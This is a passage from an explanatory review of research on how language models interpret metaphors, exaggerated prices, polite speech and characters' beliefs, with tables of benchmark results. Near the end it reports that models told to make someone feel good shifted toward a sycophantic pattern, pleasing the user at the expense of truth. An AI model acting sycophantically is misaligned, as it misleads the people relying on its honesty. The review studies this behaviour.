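| Which thing the speaker describes, and what they compare it to | 2.63 | 3.84 |
| The question the speaker is addressing | 2.76 | 3.74 |
| What the two things have in common | 2.72 | 3.68 |

Curie performed at chance when the examples contained only answers and above chance when the examples included the speaker's question, though the difference between the two fell just short of statistical significance. DaVinci already scored so high that it had little room to improve. It did best with the simplest analysis, which only identified the two halves of the comparison.

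A model can also write down the right step and then fail to use it. For "Love is a flower", Curie wrote that a flower is beautiful but then chose "Love is an emotion" over "Love is beautiful and grows".

### A toaster for 1,000 dollars

Tsvilodub and colleagues followed this approach for number words. Their prompt contains one worked example, in which Anne tells a friend that the toaster she bought cost $1,000. The reasoning covers the main parts of the RSA model. Anne may want to convey the exact price, her attitude, or both. A toaster is unlikely to cost $1,000, so she probably isn't reporting the exact price. She more likely wants to convey that she is upset about the price.

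They also wrote two shorter versions, one with reasoning only about what toasters cost and one with reasoning only about Anne's possible goals. These are the correlations between the models' interpretations and people's:

| Worked example | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.528 | 0.365 |
| Goals and prices | 0.579 | 0.558 | 0.603 |
| Prices only | 0.70 | 0.596 | 0.774 |
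| Goals only | 0.472 | 0.552 | 0.501 |

All three prompts raised the correlation with people's answers for all three models, and the prompt that covered only prices raised it most. With that prompt, Gemini's answers accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's, GPT-4o-mini's for 49% and Claude's for 36%.

The models' price priors closely resembled people's, so they already had the knowledge that the best prompt drew on. The example in that prompt was about a toaster and gave no prices for watches or laptops. This suggests that the models' main problem was failing to apply their knowledge of prices when interpreting the buyer's remark. An inability to reason about goals seems less likely to be the main problem, because the models improved most with an example that didn't mention goals.

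But in the RSA model, a nonliteral reading also requires considering the speaker's goals. After reasoning about prices, the language models either added that step themselves or used a shortcut. For example, a language model that assumes a normal price whenever the stated one is absurd would often get the price right without inferring why the speaker exaggerated.

The question about the buyer's annoyance could distinguish between these explanations, because the shortcut gives a model no basis for interpreting an exaggeration as a complaint. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the worked examples only on the price questions, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

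Of the three models, Claude had the most human-like price and affect priors, so a reminder to use them should have helped it the most, but it helped Claude the least. Something other than a failure to take prices into account must explain much of Claude's mismatch with people.

### What else differs between the prompts

The three worked examples differ in their questions and answers as well as their reasoning. In the full version, the question is how likely Anne is to think that the toaster is expensive, and the answer is 0.9. In the two shorter versions, the question is how likely the toaster is to have cost $50, and the answer is 0.75. The shorter versions match the test more closely, because the test questions are about how likely an item is to have cost a certain amount.

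The shorter examples therefore show the model a nonliteral answer, in which a low price can get a high rating after an absurdly high number. The full example doesn't show this, which may be why it helped less than the example about prices. So the full example's lower correlations are poor evidence that the reasoning about goals interfered.

Comparing the two shorter prompts is fairer, because they share the story, the question and the answer of 0.75. The prompt about prices still led by 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.04 for Claude. The answer can't explain these differences, but two other features of the prompts might.

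The example about prices gives $50 as a normal price for a toaster, which is also a normal price for a kettle. A model could reuse the figure in the kettle questions without using its own knowledge. That figure wouldn't work for laptops, so separate results for each item would show how much this affects the results.

The other is that the example about goals skips a step. It goes from the conclusion that Anne probably wants to convey her attitude to a probability of 0.75 that the toaster cost $50, which doesn't follow without knowing what toasters cost. A model that learns from this example learns an incomplete argument, so results from this prompt may understate how much reasoning about goals can help.

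The experiment lacked a control prompt with the same story and the answer 0.75 but no reasoning. Prystawski and colleagues had such a control for metaphors. The results still allow a rough estimate of how much the story and its answer helped. If the reasoning about goals did no harm, the story and answer can account for at most the gains from the goals prompt, which were 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.02 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini. The gains from the prices prompt were 0.29, 0.07 and 0.41, so most of each gain would come from what that example says about prices.

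It is also unclear whether the models wrote out any steps. Both shorter prompts include the instruction "Write ONLY your final answer". A model that followed it would have read the reasoning about the toaster and then rated the kettle without writing any reasoning of its own. This matters because a sentence the model itself writes, such as one saying that laptops rarely cost 50 dollars, can influence the rating that follows.

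A prompt can also give more general help without showing the model an answer. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) describes prompts that summarize Grice's theory and Relevance Theory, a later account of how listeners look for the relevance of a remark. The summaries contain no facts about kettles, so any improvement is unlikely to come from new information about prices.

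### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't reach

Research on factual questions makes it more plausible that a model can have knowledge without using it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning first let models give correct answers they almost never reached otherwise, even though the questions required only recalling a single fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models can recall 10–20% of facts only by thinking first. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest.

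Models trained to reason don't necessarily reason well by default when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), four such models recalled facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or programming. The paper attributes this to their training, which rewarded them for solving problems, a task that takes a different kind of reasoning from recalling facts.

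The parallel with number words is only partial. These studies concern facts that a model can't produce even when asked, whereas the number-word models rated prices well when asked. They presumably had trouble recognizing that the prices were relevant.

Recalling facts first also carries a risk. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model states a false fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false. A model that wrongly states that laptops cost about 50 dollars will be worse at interpreting Fred's remark about his laptop. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Longer reasoning is not helpful in itself, and it made many models interpret words like "some" more literally.

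### Training models to consider what else a speaker could have said

A prompt that spells out the reasoning steps helps only when someone includes it, but training could get a model to use the steps without being prompted. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, trained three small language models to decide whether an indirect answer means yes or no. For example, answering "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" means yes. Training on written reasoning together with the correct answers raised accuracy by 11.12 percentage points more than training on the answers alone.

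In this comparison, both groups of models saw the correct answers, a control that is missing for the toaster prompts. But a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the reasoning that supports those answers, so the small models may have learned facts from it as well as a way of reasoning.

*PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training each model on material it had generated itself. The method teaches counterfactual reasoning, in which the model compares what a speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. For example, if the speaker had meant X, they would probably have said Y. They said Z instead, so they probably meant W. The RSA listener computes the same comparison numerically.

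For Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the training went as follows:

1. The model wrote 6,000 short situations, each with a question about what someone meant and a correct answer. It then judged their quality, and Park and colleagues kept the better half.
2. The model answered these questions with detailed instructions to reason counterfactually. Park and colleagues kept 2,816 responses whose final answers the model itself judged correct.
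3. They trained the model on nearly all of these responses with the instructions removed, so that it would learn to reason this way without being told to.
4. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and receives a reward for good ones. The original version of the model judged which answers were correct.

The control used the same steps, except that the instructions in step 2 were to consider the context and the implied meaning without comparing alternatives. The three tests below measure accuracy. PragMega covers several kinds of implied meaning, Ludwig consists of indirect yes-or-no answers, and MetoQA tests whether a model can identify what an expression stands for when it names something related, as when "the White House" means the president's staff.

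| | PragMega | Ludwig | MetoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 81.7% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| Control | 84.6% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| Counterfactual training | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.3% |
| People | 86.4% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

Counterfactual training raised average accuracy by 5.5 points, but control training raised it by 3.0, so more than half of the gain came from practicing on implied meanings in general. The benefit of comparing alternatives is clearest on MetoQA. On PragMega it is 1.2 points, less than half the standard error of either score. When Park and colleagues averaged three training runs, the results exceeded the control's scores in the table by 1.4 points on PragMega, 0.7 on Ludwig and 3.7 on MetoQA.

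Their analysis of the remaining mistakes on PragMega fits the idea that comparing alternatives helps models avoid overly literal readings. After training, overly literal interpretations fell from 30 to 15, and failures to grasp the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22. Unsupported inferences did not become rarer, so the trained model was no better at checking whether the context supported a nonliteral reading.

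Since the model wrote and judged its own training examples, the improvement probably didn't come from new facts. The model could already reason this way when instructed, and training made it do so without instructions. The price reminder suggests the same kind of failure to use an existing ability. The model's judging was imperfect, though, and agreed with people's 80% of the time on the 100 answers that people also checked.

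Even with near-human accuracy, the model might not rate kettle prices as people do. Running the number-word experiment on it before and after training would test this directly.

### A language model inside an explicit procedure

A researcher can also have an ordinary program control the order of the steps and use the language model only for the individual steps. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this approach SAGE in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*. The language model acts as a proposer, which suggests things a speaker might have said or meant, and as an evaluator, which judges them, for instance by deciding which of two sentences is more complex. Fixed rules then combine the results.

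One of their programs interprets sentences such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die." The wording suggests that something unusual happened, because a speaker who meant an ordinary killing would have said "killed". The program compares an ordinary and an unusual interpretation. For each, the language model proposes three natural ways to express it and judges whether they are simpler than the original sentence. The program rules out any interpretation that has a simpler expression, then chooses the more typical of those that remain.

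With GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, the program chose the unusual interpretation of such sentences about 80% of the time. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 almost always chose the ordinary one. But for sentences with plain "killed", its direct answers were nearly always right, while the program was right only about 80% of the time. The program therefore improved results on the hard sentences but made them worse on the easy ones.

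A second program handles a wider range of remarks. If someone asks how Alex did at a talent show and Betsy replies "Alex sang a song", she probably means that the performance was dull. The program checks Betsy's reply against Grice's maxims, picks the maxim she most likely violated, and has the language model suggest four things she could have meant. It then matches these to the answer options. Compared with asking the model directly, the program multiplied the odds of choosing the intended meaning by about 3.5 for GPT-3.5 and 1.3 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, did not improve. DaVinci's small gains on metaphors follow the same pattern.

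Most of the benefit seems to come from listing several possible meanings before choosing one, and it did not depend on Grice's maxims. Averaged over the three language models, the full program roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. A version with no maxims multiplied the odds by about 1.75. A version with absurd substitutes for the maxims, such as checking whether Betsy's reply was relevant to building a house, had almost the same effect as the version with none.

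Human ratings are part of the evidence that language models are good at proposing interpretations. People rated the models' interpretations about as natural as ones the researchers had written, with a difference of less than 3 points on a 100-point scale. But these ratings are a weak test. In most conditions, people also didn't clearly rate the intended meaning above the literal one, and 83% of them set at least one slider wrongly in an attention check. Excluding those people did not change the overall pattern.

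As evaluators, the models correctly judged which of two situations was more typical in 92.5% of 62 cases. They did worse on theoretical questions, correctly judging whether one sentence contained only information from another 82% of the time. When asked whether a reply violated one of Grice's maxims, GPT-3.5 nearly always answered yes, even for direct answers, while people usually answered no.

This difference may help explain why the toaster example worked better with prices than with goals. What a toaster normally costs is an everyday question, while the question of which of several communicative goals a remark fits comes from a theory. A prompt that describes the speaker's goals in theoretical terms may therefore help models little, even if they do neglect those goals. A better test would be an example that asked whether Anne was reporting a price or complaining about one.

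## Do models fail to use what they know in social reasoning too?

Many language models can tell that a character in a story doesn't know something, but still predict that the character will act on it. This looks like the number-word result, in which models knew what a kettle costs but didn't use that knowledge to interpret a remark. But the gap between what models know and what they use varies widely across models and tests, and some of it may come from how researchers ask the questions.

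Psychologists call the ability to recognize what someone believes *explicit* theory of mind. *Applied* theory of mind is the ability to use that belief to predict or judge what the person does. Trott and Bergen draw much the same distinction between working out what a speaker knows and using it to interpret a remark.

### Moldy chips

SimpleToM tests both abilities with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

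- Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mold? (No.)
- Behavior: will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (Pay.)
- Judgment: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words like "notice" and "believe", so the model has to work out for itself that Mary can't see into the can. Gu and colleagues had language models write 3,600 stories and kept only those that three human checkers all accepted. These are some of the results, where guessing would score 50%:

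| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (2024) | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A judgment score of 10% is much worse than guessing. The model consistently labels Mary's purchase of moldy chips unreasonable, even though she has no way of knowing about the mold. On a sample of 50 stories, people's accuracy fell much less from one question to the next.

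GPT-5 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama both show the gap, so size alone doesn't remove it. But the newest model tested is GPT-5, from August 2025, so these results don't show how the stronger models of late 2026 would do.

One of GPT-4o's written answers shows how the error can arise. In the scenario, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbor sees her. GPT-4o wrote that the neighbor would keep away "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, but it didn't address whether the neighbor could know.

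A general instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4o's judgment accuracy from 15.3% to 39.2%. When the instruction also mentioned what each person is aware of, accuracy reached 86.7%. GPT-4o could evidently make the inference, but usually didn't without a hint about what to consider.

### A possible bias toward "no"

The awareness scores may overstate what the models recognize. Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the hidden fact, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no". A model that tends to say "no" would score close to 100% without understanding the story. The right answer to the judgment question is always "reasonable", so a model biased toward negative answers would also do very badly on it.

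GPT-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, fits this pattern. Saxena and colleagues found that it answered 100% of the awareness questions correctly but only 3.1% of the judgment questions. Testing it on stories in which the character does know about the mold would show whether it can distinguish characters who know from those who don't. Gu and colleagues left such stories out because a model could predict the character's behavior in them from the facts, without considering what the character believes.

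This explanation is less convincing for the larger models. Gu and colleagues tried several wordings of the judgment question on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B, and accuracy never rose above 30%. In one version, they asked whether the character's choice was *wrong*, so a bias toward answering "no" should have raised accuracy. The bias also can't explain the errors on behavior questions, where neither option is negative, so those errors are better evidence that models fail to apply what they recognize.

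### What a reminder can recover

Saxena and colleagues tested whether help closes the gap in three small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B. The simplest help was a reminder. They asked the model the awareness question first, then included both that question and the model's answer in the prompt for the behavior or judgment question.

They also tried giving the model one solved behavior question from the same family of stories. In one version, the solved question appeared in the prompt as a worked example. In another, they used it for a very brief round of training, which adjusted a small set of added weights in three steps, and they undid the changes before the next test question. These are the results for Llama, which answered over 99% of the awareness questions correctly with or without help:

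| Help | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Reminder | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Worked example | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Brief training | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7% | 33.7% |

Saxena and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap, missing capacity and unused competence. The large gain from the reminder supports unused competence, at least for behavior. The reminder contained only the model's own answer, so it added no information about Mary. But it did indicate that her awareness matters, which may be what the model had failed to take into account.

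The gains from the solved questions are harder to interpret because each solved question includes a correct answer. A model could learn from it that characters in these stories usually do the ordinary thing, and then answer without considering what the characters believe. When Saxena and colleagues trained Llama on the stories without the answers, its overall accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 51.7%. With the answers, it reached 54.2%. They therefore don't treat recovery as proof that the model already had all the necessary knowledge.

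None of this help raised Llama's judgment accuracy above 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, reached 96.5% when Gu and colleagues gave it both the reminder and the instruction to consider what each person is aware of.

### Results that don't fit the simple picture

The worked example more than doubled Llama's accuracy on behavior but nearly halved its accuracy on judgment. Qwen also improved on behavior, from 50.7% to 60.5%, but fell on judgment, from 74.0% to 45.4%. GPT-oss improved on judgment, but only from 3.1% to 26.8%. If the example had taught Llama and Qwen to use what a character believes, both of their scores should have gone up. They may have learned something narrower, such as how to answer behavior questions.

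Even without help, Qwen did better on judgment than on behavior. This is surprising if judging an action requires first working out what someone with the character's beliefs would do, as Gu and colleagues assume. Qwen may have reached many of its judgments in some other way.

On another benchmark, DynToM, the gap was reversed, and Qwen did better on applied questions than on explicit ones. Each DynToM story follows two characters through five scenes. The explicit questions ask what a character believes, feels, intends or does in one scene, and the applied questions ask how this changes across scenes. Qwen answered 30.5% of the explicit questions correctly and 37.8% of the applied ones, where guessing would score about 14%. It got the characters' states in single scenes wrong so often that it can't have answered all of the applied questions by tracking them. Perhaps it picked the option that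 best fit the overall plot.

DynToM also allows a more direct test of missing capacity. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct mental states for every scene, so the models no longer had to infer them. Overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama, so having the correct states was not enough for these models to answer reliably. But the table may have been hard for Llama to use, since it reached 32.6% with worked examples.

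The size of the gap also depends on how researchers collect the answers. The two SimpleToM studies report quite different scores for the same models:

| Model and study | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gu and colleagues | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Saxena and colleagues | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Gu and colleagues | 76.4% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
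| Qwen-2.5-7B, Saxena and colleagues | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% |

Gu and colleagues had the models write their answers, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the models assigned to the text of each option. This could explain much of the difference, though the prompts also differed. Comparisons within one study, such as Llama with and without the reminder, are more reliable than any single figure for the gap.

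### Right answers and ranges of readings

Models may make errors in SimpleToM and the number-word study for the same reason. In SimpleToM, the story states that the chips are moldy, but the reader has to infer that Mary doesn't know. In the number-word study, the buyer states a price of 10,000 dollars, but the listener has to remember what kettles normally cost. When the models err in either study, they tend to go by the stated fact, and a prompt that draws attention to the unstated one helps.

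The two cases have different standards of correctness, though. Mary will almost certainly pay for the chips, so a model that predicts otherwise is wrong. People interpret a remark about a kettle in a range of ways, so there is no single right answer.

A right-or-wrong score also doesn't show how large an error is. A model that gives Mary a 45% chance of paying gets the same score as one that gives her a 1% chance.

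The two studies also gave models different kinds of help. The SimpleToM reminder repeated the model's own answer, while the toaster example in the number-word study came from the researchers and included a normal price and a finished rating. The closest equivalent to the SimpleToM reminder for number words would be to show a model its own ratings of kettle prices before it interprets the remark.

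### Judging a sentence and producing one

A model can also recognize good language use without producing it. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, gave 14 language models the same material in two roles. The models answered questions or completed sentences as speakers, and evaluated answers or completed sentences as judges.

One task tested small words that imply how many things there are. "The sun" is normal because there is only one, while "a sun" suggests that there are others. The models read short German stories and chose between the equivalents of "the" and "a", or "both" and "all". As judges, they decided whether a completed sentence was appropriate. The judges saw good and bad sentences, so a model couldn't get a high score by always approving. These are some of the accuracies:

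| Model | As judge | As speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |

Qwen and GPT-4o were much better judges than speakers, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were better speakers. The weaker speakers had the most trouble when the right word was "the". Many of them wrote "a" instead, though they reliably rejected it as judges. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that models may partly copy "a" from the preceding sentence. If so, these models can identify the right word, but a tendency to repeat earlier text overrides that ability when they write.

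Another task used German questions about politics that contained a false assumption, just as "How old is the current king of France?" assumes that France has a king. A good speaker rejects the assumption instead of answering. On one of the two sets of questions, GPT-4o rejected the assumption in 38% of its answers, but as a judge it correctly classified 63% of answers as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or being unclear. On the other set, it did slightly better as a speaker, rejecting the assumption in 84% of its answers and classifying 78% of answers correctly as a judge.

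This comparison favors the judges, because Sieker and Zarrieß told them what the false assumption was, while the speakers had to notice it themselves. A speaker may therefore have failed because it didn't notice the assumption or didn't recall the relevant fact. The small models' scores are also less impressive than they look. Mistral-7B rose from 2% as a speaker to 33% as a judge on one set, but guessing among the three labels would score about the same.

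In a third task, on logical deduction, GPT-4.1 did better at completing conclusions (69%) than at judging them (41%), and GPT-5 scored 100% in both roles. Some other results mostly reflect formatting. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 5% as a judge because nearly all of its answers broke the required format.

These differences matter for the number-word study because it measured utterance likelihoods with a judging task, in which models rated how likely a speaker was to say something. A model with odd ratings might still choose sensible numbers when it completes the buyer's sentence itself, or the reverse. GPT-4o-mini filled in the price in only one run, which is too little evidence to tell whether this happens.

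### Learning what a traveler wants

Conversations also require people to revise their beliefs as they learn more. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Qiu and colleagues (2025), tests whether language models can do this when recommending flights. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights, which differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. It then learns which flight the traveler preferred. The traveler's tastes stay the same, so the model's recommendations should improve. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often use simple rules instead, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

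Training helps, but the choice of training material matters. A model can be trained on the flights that travelers actually preferred, or on the recommendations of an ideal assistant, a program that updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. The ideal assistant is sometimes wrong about what the traveler wants, especially at first. But its recommendations always follow from the evidence so far, while the traveler's actual choice may depend on tastes that nobody could have inferred yet.

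Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, separated what these models believe about the traveler from how they use those beliefs. They estimated the beliefs from the models' internal activity and entered them into the ideal assistant's formula for choosing a flight. This is the same idea as the LM-RSA, which runs a cognitive model on a language model's own priors. The figures show how often each recommendation matched the ideal assistant's, for versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B:

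| Training material | The model's own recommendation | Calculated from its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Travelers' actual choices | 69% | 78% |
| The ideal assistant's recommendations | 84% | 86% |

The model trained on actual choices scores 31 percentage points below the ideal assistant. It loses 9 of those points by not making full use of its beliefs, and the other 22 come from the beliefs themselves, at least as measured here. The model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations loses only 2 points by using its beliefs imperfectly, so nearly all of its remaining error comes from the beliefs.

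Without this training, Gemma performed close to chance, and its internal activity contained almost no information about the traveler's tastes. Its failure therefore looks more like missing knowledge than unused knowledge. Some of the error that the calculation assigns to beliefs may be measurement error, because the method can't distinguish inaccurate beliefs from beliefs it reads inaccurately. The study also covers only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

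The flight task gives every model the same kind of evidence, but in many situations a model has to choose which evidence to gather. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. Longer reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions but only slightly better at choosing which evidence to gather.

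## What can be learned by fitting a cognitive model to a language model's choices?

Fitting a cognitive model to a language model's choices can show how the language model weighs competing goals, such as honesty and kindness. The estimated weights depend on assumptions that researchers have only partly checked.

In the number-word study, researchers measured each component by asking about it. To fit a cognitive model, researchers instead record which answers a language model chooses in many situations, then search for the cognitive model's settings, or parameters, that best explain those choices. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call this parameter estimation. If the cognitive model is wrong, the search still returns values, but they may not mean much.

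### What to say about an awful cake

Suppose a friend has baked an awful cake and asks how it tasted. "It was terrible" is honest but hurtful, and "It was amazing" is kind but false. "It wasn't amazing" is true and hurts less. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, explain such answers with an RSA model whose speaker cares about three things:

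- Informational utility is higher the more likely the listener is to work out what the speaker really thought.
- Social utility is higher the better the listener will believe the cake was.
- Presentational utility is higher the more the answer makes the speaker appear to have a certain balance of honesty and kindness.

Presentational utility requires a listener who thinks about the speaker's motives and might wonder, "Was she just being nice?" The model therefore contains a simpler speaker, S₁, whom this listener has in mind. S₁ cares only about information and feelings:

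S₁(u | s, φ) ∝ exp(α × [φ × log L₀(s | u) + (1 − φ) × V(u)])

Here, s is how good the cake really was, from zero to three hearts, and V(u) is the number of hearts a literal listener expects after hearing u. The weight φ (phi) runs from 0 for a speaker who cares only about feelings to 1 for one who cares only about information. The formula leaves out the small penalty for saying an extra word.

The literal meanings come from people's judgments. A reimplementation of the model, also titled *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, lists the answers of 49 people who judged whether each adjective fit each rating. One person accepted "amazing" for zero hearts, one for one heart, seven for two and 47 for three. If everyone else would accept "not amazing", the counts for that answer are 48, 48, 42 and 2. Dividing by their total gives an awful cake a probability of 34%. The same calculation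 for three possible answers gives:

| Answer | Probability of zero hearts | Hearts the listener expects |
|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 64% | 0.4 |
| "Not amazing" | 34% | 1.0 |
| "Amazing" | 2% | 2.8 |

If these were the only answers and α were 4, S₁ would choose among them this often after tasting an awful cake:

| Weight on information (φ) | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
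| 0.2 | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 26% | under 1% |

Fitting uses this table in reverse, to estimate φ from someone's answers. If they say "not amazing" about four times in ten and each of the other answers about three times in ten, the best estimate of φ is about 0.4.

The listener makes a similar inference, but has to guess the quality of the cake at the same time. If the three values of φ are equally likely beforehand, the most probable value is 0.2 after "amazing" and 0.7 after "terrible". A speaker who wants to appear to have a φ of 0.4 does best with "not amazing", which gives that value a probability of 39%, compared with 27% after "terrible" and 33% after "amazing".

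The full speaker, S₂, anticipates this listener and adds up all three utilities:

U(u) = ω_inf × log L₁(s | u) + ω_soc × V₁(u) + ω_pres × log L₁(φ | u) − C(u)

S₂ chooses each answer with a probability proportional to exp(α × U). The weights ω (omega) add up to one and set how much each utility matters. V₁ is the number of hearts the pragmatic listener expects. For this speaker, φ is now the balance the speaker wants to *appear* to have, rather than a real priority.

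### How people weigh the three goals

Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people scenes in which Ann has to comment on Bob's work, such as a poem. Each scene included how many hearts Ann thought the work deserved and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants chose what she would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about bad work, participants chose "It wasn't" more often than when she had only one of these goals.

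The researchers then estimated the weights separately for each goal:

| Ann's goal | Informational (ω_inf) | Social (ω_soc) | Presentational (ω_pres) | Projected balance (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The presentational weight is largest in every row, although the instructions never mentioned how Ann would look. The social weight is highest when the goal is to be kind, as expected.

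The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in people's choices, but a version without social utility reached 96%. Yoon and colleagues warn that such figures can be inflated when people almost never choose certain answers, so they also compared how probable each version made the data, averaged over its possible parameter values. This comparison penalizes needless flexibility. The full model made the data at least 50,000 times more probable than the next best version did. It was also the only version that strongly favored "not terrible" and "not bad" for awful work when Ann had both goals.

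That last prediction is sensitive to modeling choices. The reimplementation could not confirm that the speaker prefers "not terrible" to "terrible" in this case. It used the raw judgments as exact word meanings, and because all 49 people had accepted "terrible" for zero hearts, it treated "not terrible" as certainly false there. Yoon and colleagues instead treated the meanings as uncertain. The reimplementation also rounded φ from 0.36 to 0.25, which may have contributed.

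### Fitting the model to language models

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) gave language models the same eight answers and the original scale of hearts. Zhao reports in a thesis of the same title that models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reproduced key effects from the human study.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) then estimated the weights in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They used scenes from the human study with a scale of one to five stars, and language models picked one of the eight answers in a multiple-choice question. The question had three framings: what the speaker in the story would say, what the user should say, and what the language model itself would say. The researchers measured word meanings separately, with yes-or-no questions about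 whether a speaker who gave the cake a certain rating thought it was "terrible", "good" and so on, so they inferred only the weights and α from the choices.

The researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning before the answer, a small reasoning budget or a medium one. For Claude, the budgets were 1,000 and 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the models had no instruction about goals, the estimated φ was 0.228 higher with a small budget than with no reasoning, and 0.211 higher with a medium budget. With reasoning, the models' answers therefore implied a speaker who gave more weight to being informative relative to being kind.

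It's less clear that reasoning caused the change. The models without reasoning were different ones: Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ChatGPT-4o instead of o4-mini. Only the small and medium budgets allow a comparison within the same model, and φ did not differ significantly between them. The informational weight also rose between the older and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not significantly for Google's.

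### Telling a language model to be kind

In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian (2025) found that instructions about goals had predictable effects on language models. Telling the models to be informative raised φ and the informational weight, while telling them to make someone feel good sharply lowered φ. When they were given both goals, φ was more balanced than their default. The models' φ varied much more across the three goals than people's, which ranged only from 0.36 to 0.49. Murthy and Qian conclude that language models can easily be made to give up some values in favor of others instead of keeping a human-like balance.

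The models received stronger instructions than the people did, though. Yoon and colleagues described a speaker who wanted to make Bob feel good "but not necessarily give informative feedback". Murthy and colleagues wrote "rather than give informative feedback", and repeated the goal in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the question. People might have shifted further if they had been told to put one goal ahead of the other. The star scale and the missing penalty for negation also make it risky to compare exact values. The human study always stated a goal, so it provides no human equivalent of the models' default behavior.

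When told to make someone feel good, all three model families moved toward the pattern that Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy, which means pleasing a user at the expense of the truth. The pattern combines a low φ, a high presentational weight, and low informational and social weights. It describes a speaker who works hard to seem kind but cares little about the truth or the listener's feelings. The shift was sharpest between no reasoning and a small reasoning budget. People given a similar goal had a social weight of 0.31, the highest of any condition.

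These models were instructed to please, so the pattern doesn't show that they are sycophantic by default. Murthy and colleagues suggest applying the method to models that developers have deliberately trained to be sycophantic. If those models showed the same pattern without the instruction, it would be much better evidence of sycophancy.

### Watching the weights during training

Fitting requires only the language model's choices, so researchers can repeat it at many points in training. Murthy and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on one of two collections of preferred and rejected answers with one of two methods, DPO or PPO, making eight combinations. In UltraFeedback, answers are preferred for qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF places more emphasis on harmlessness.

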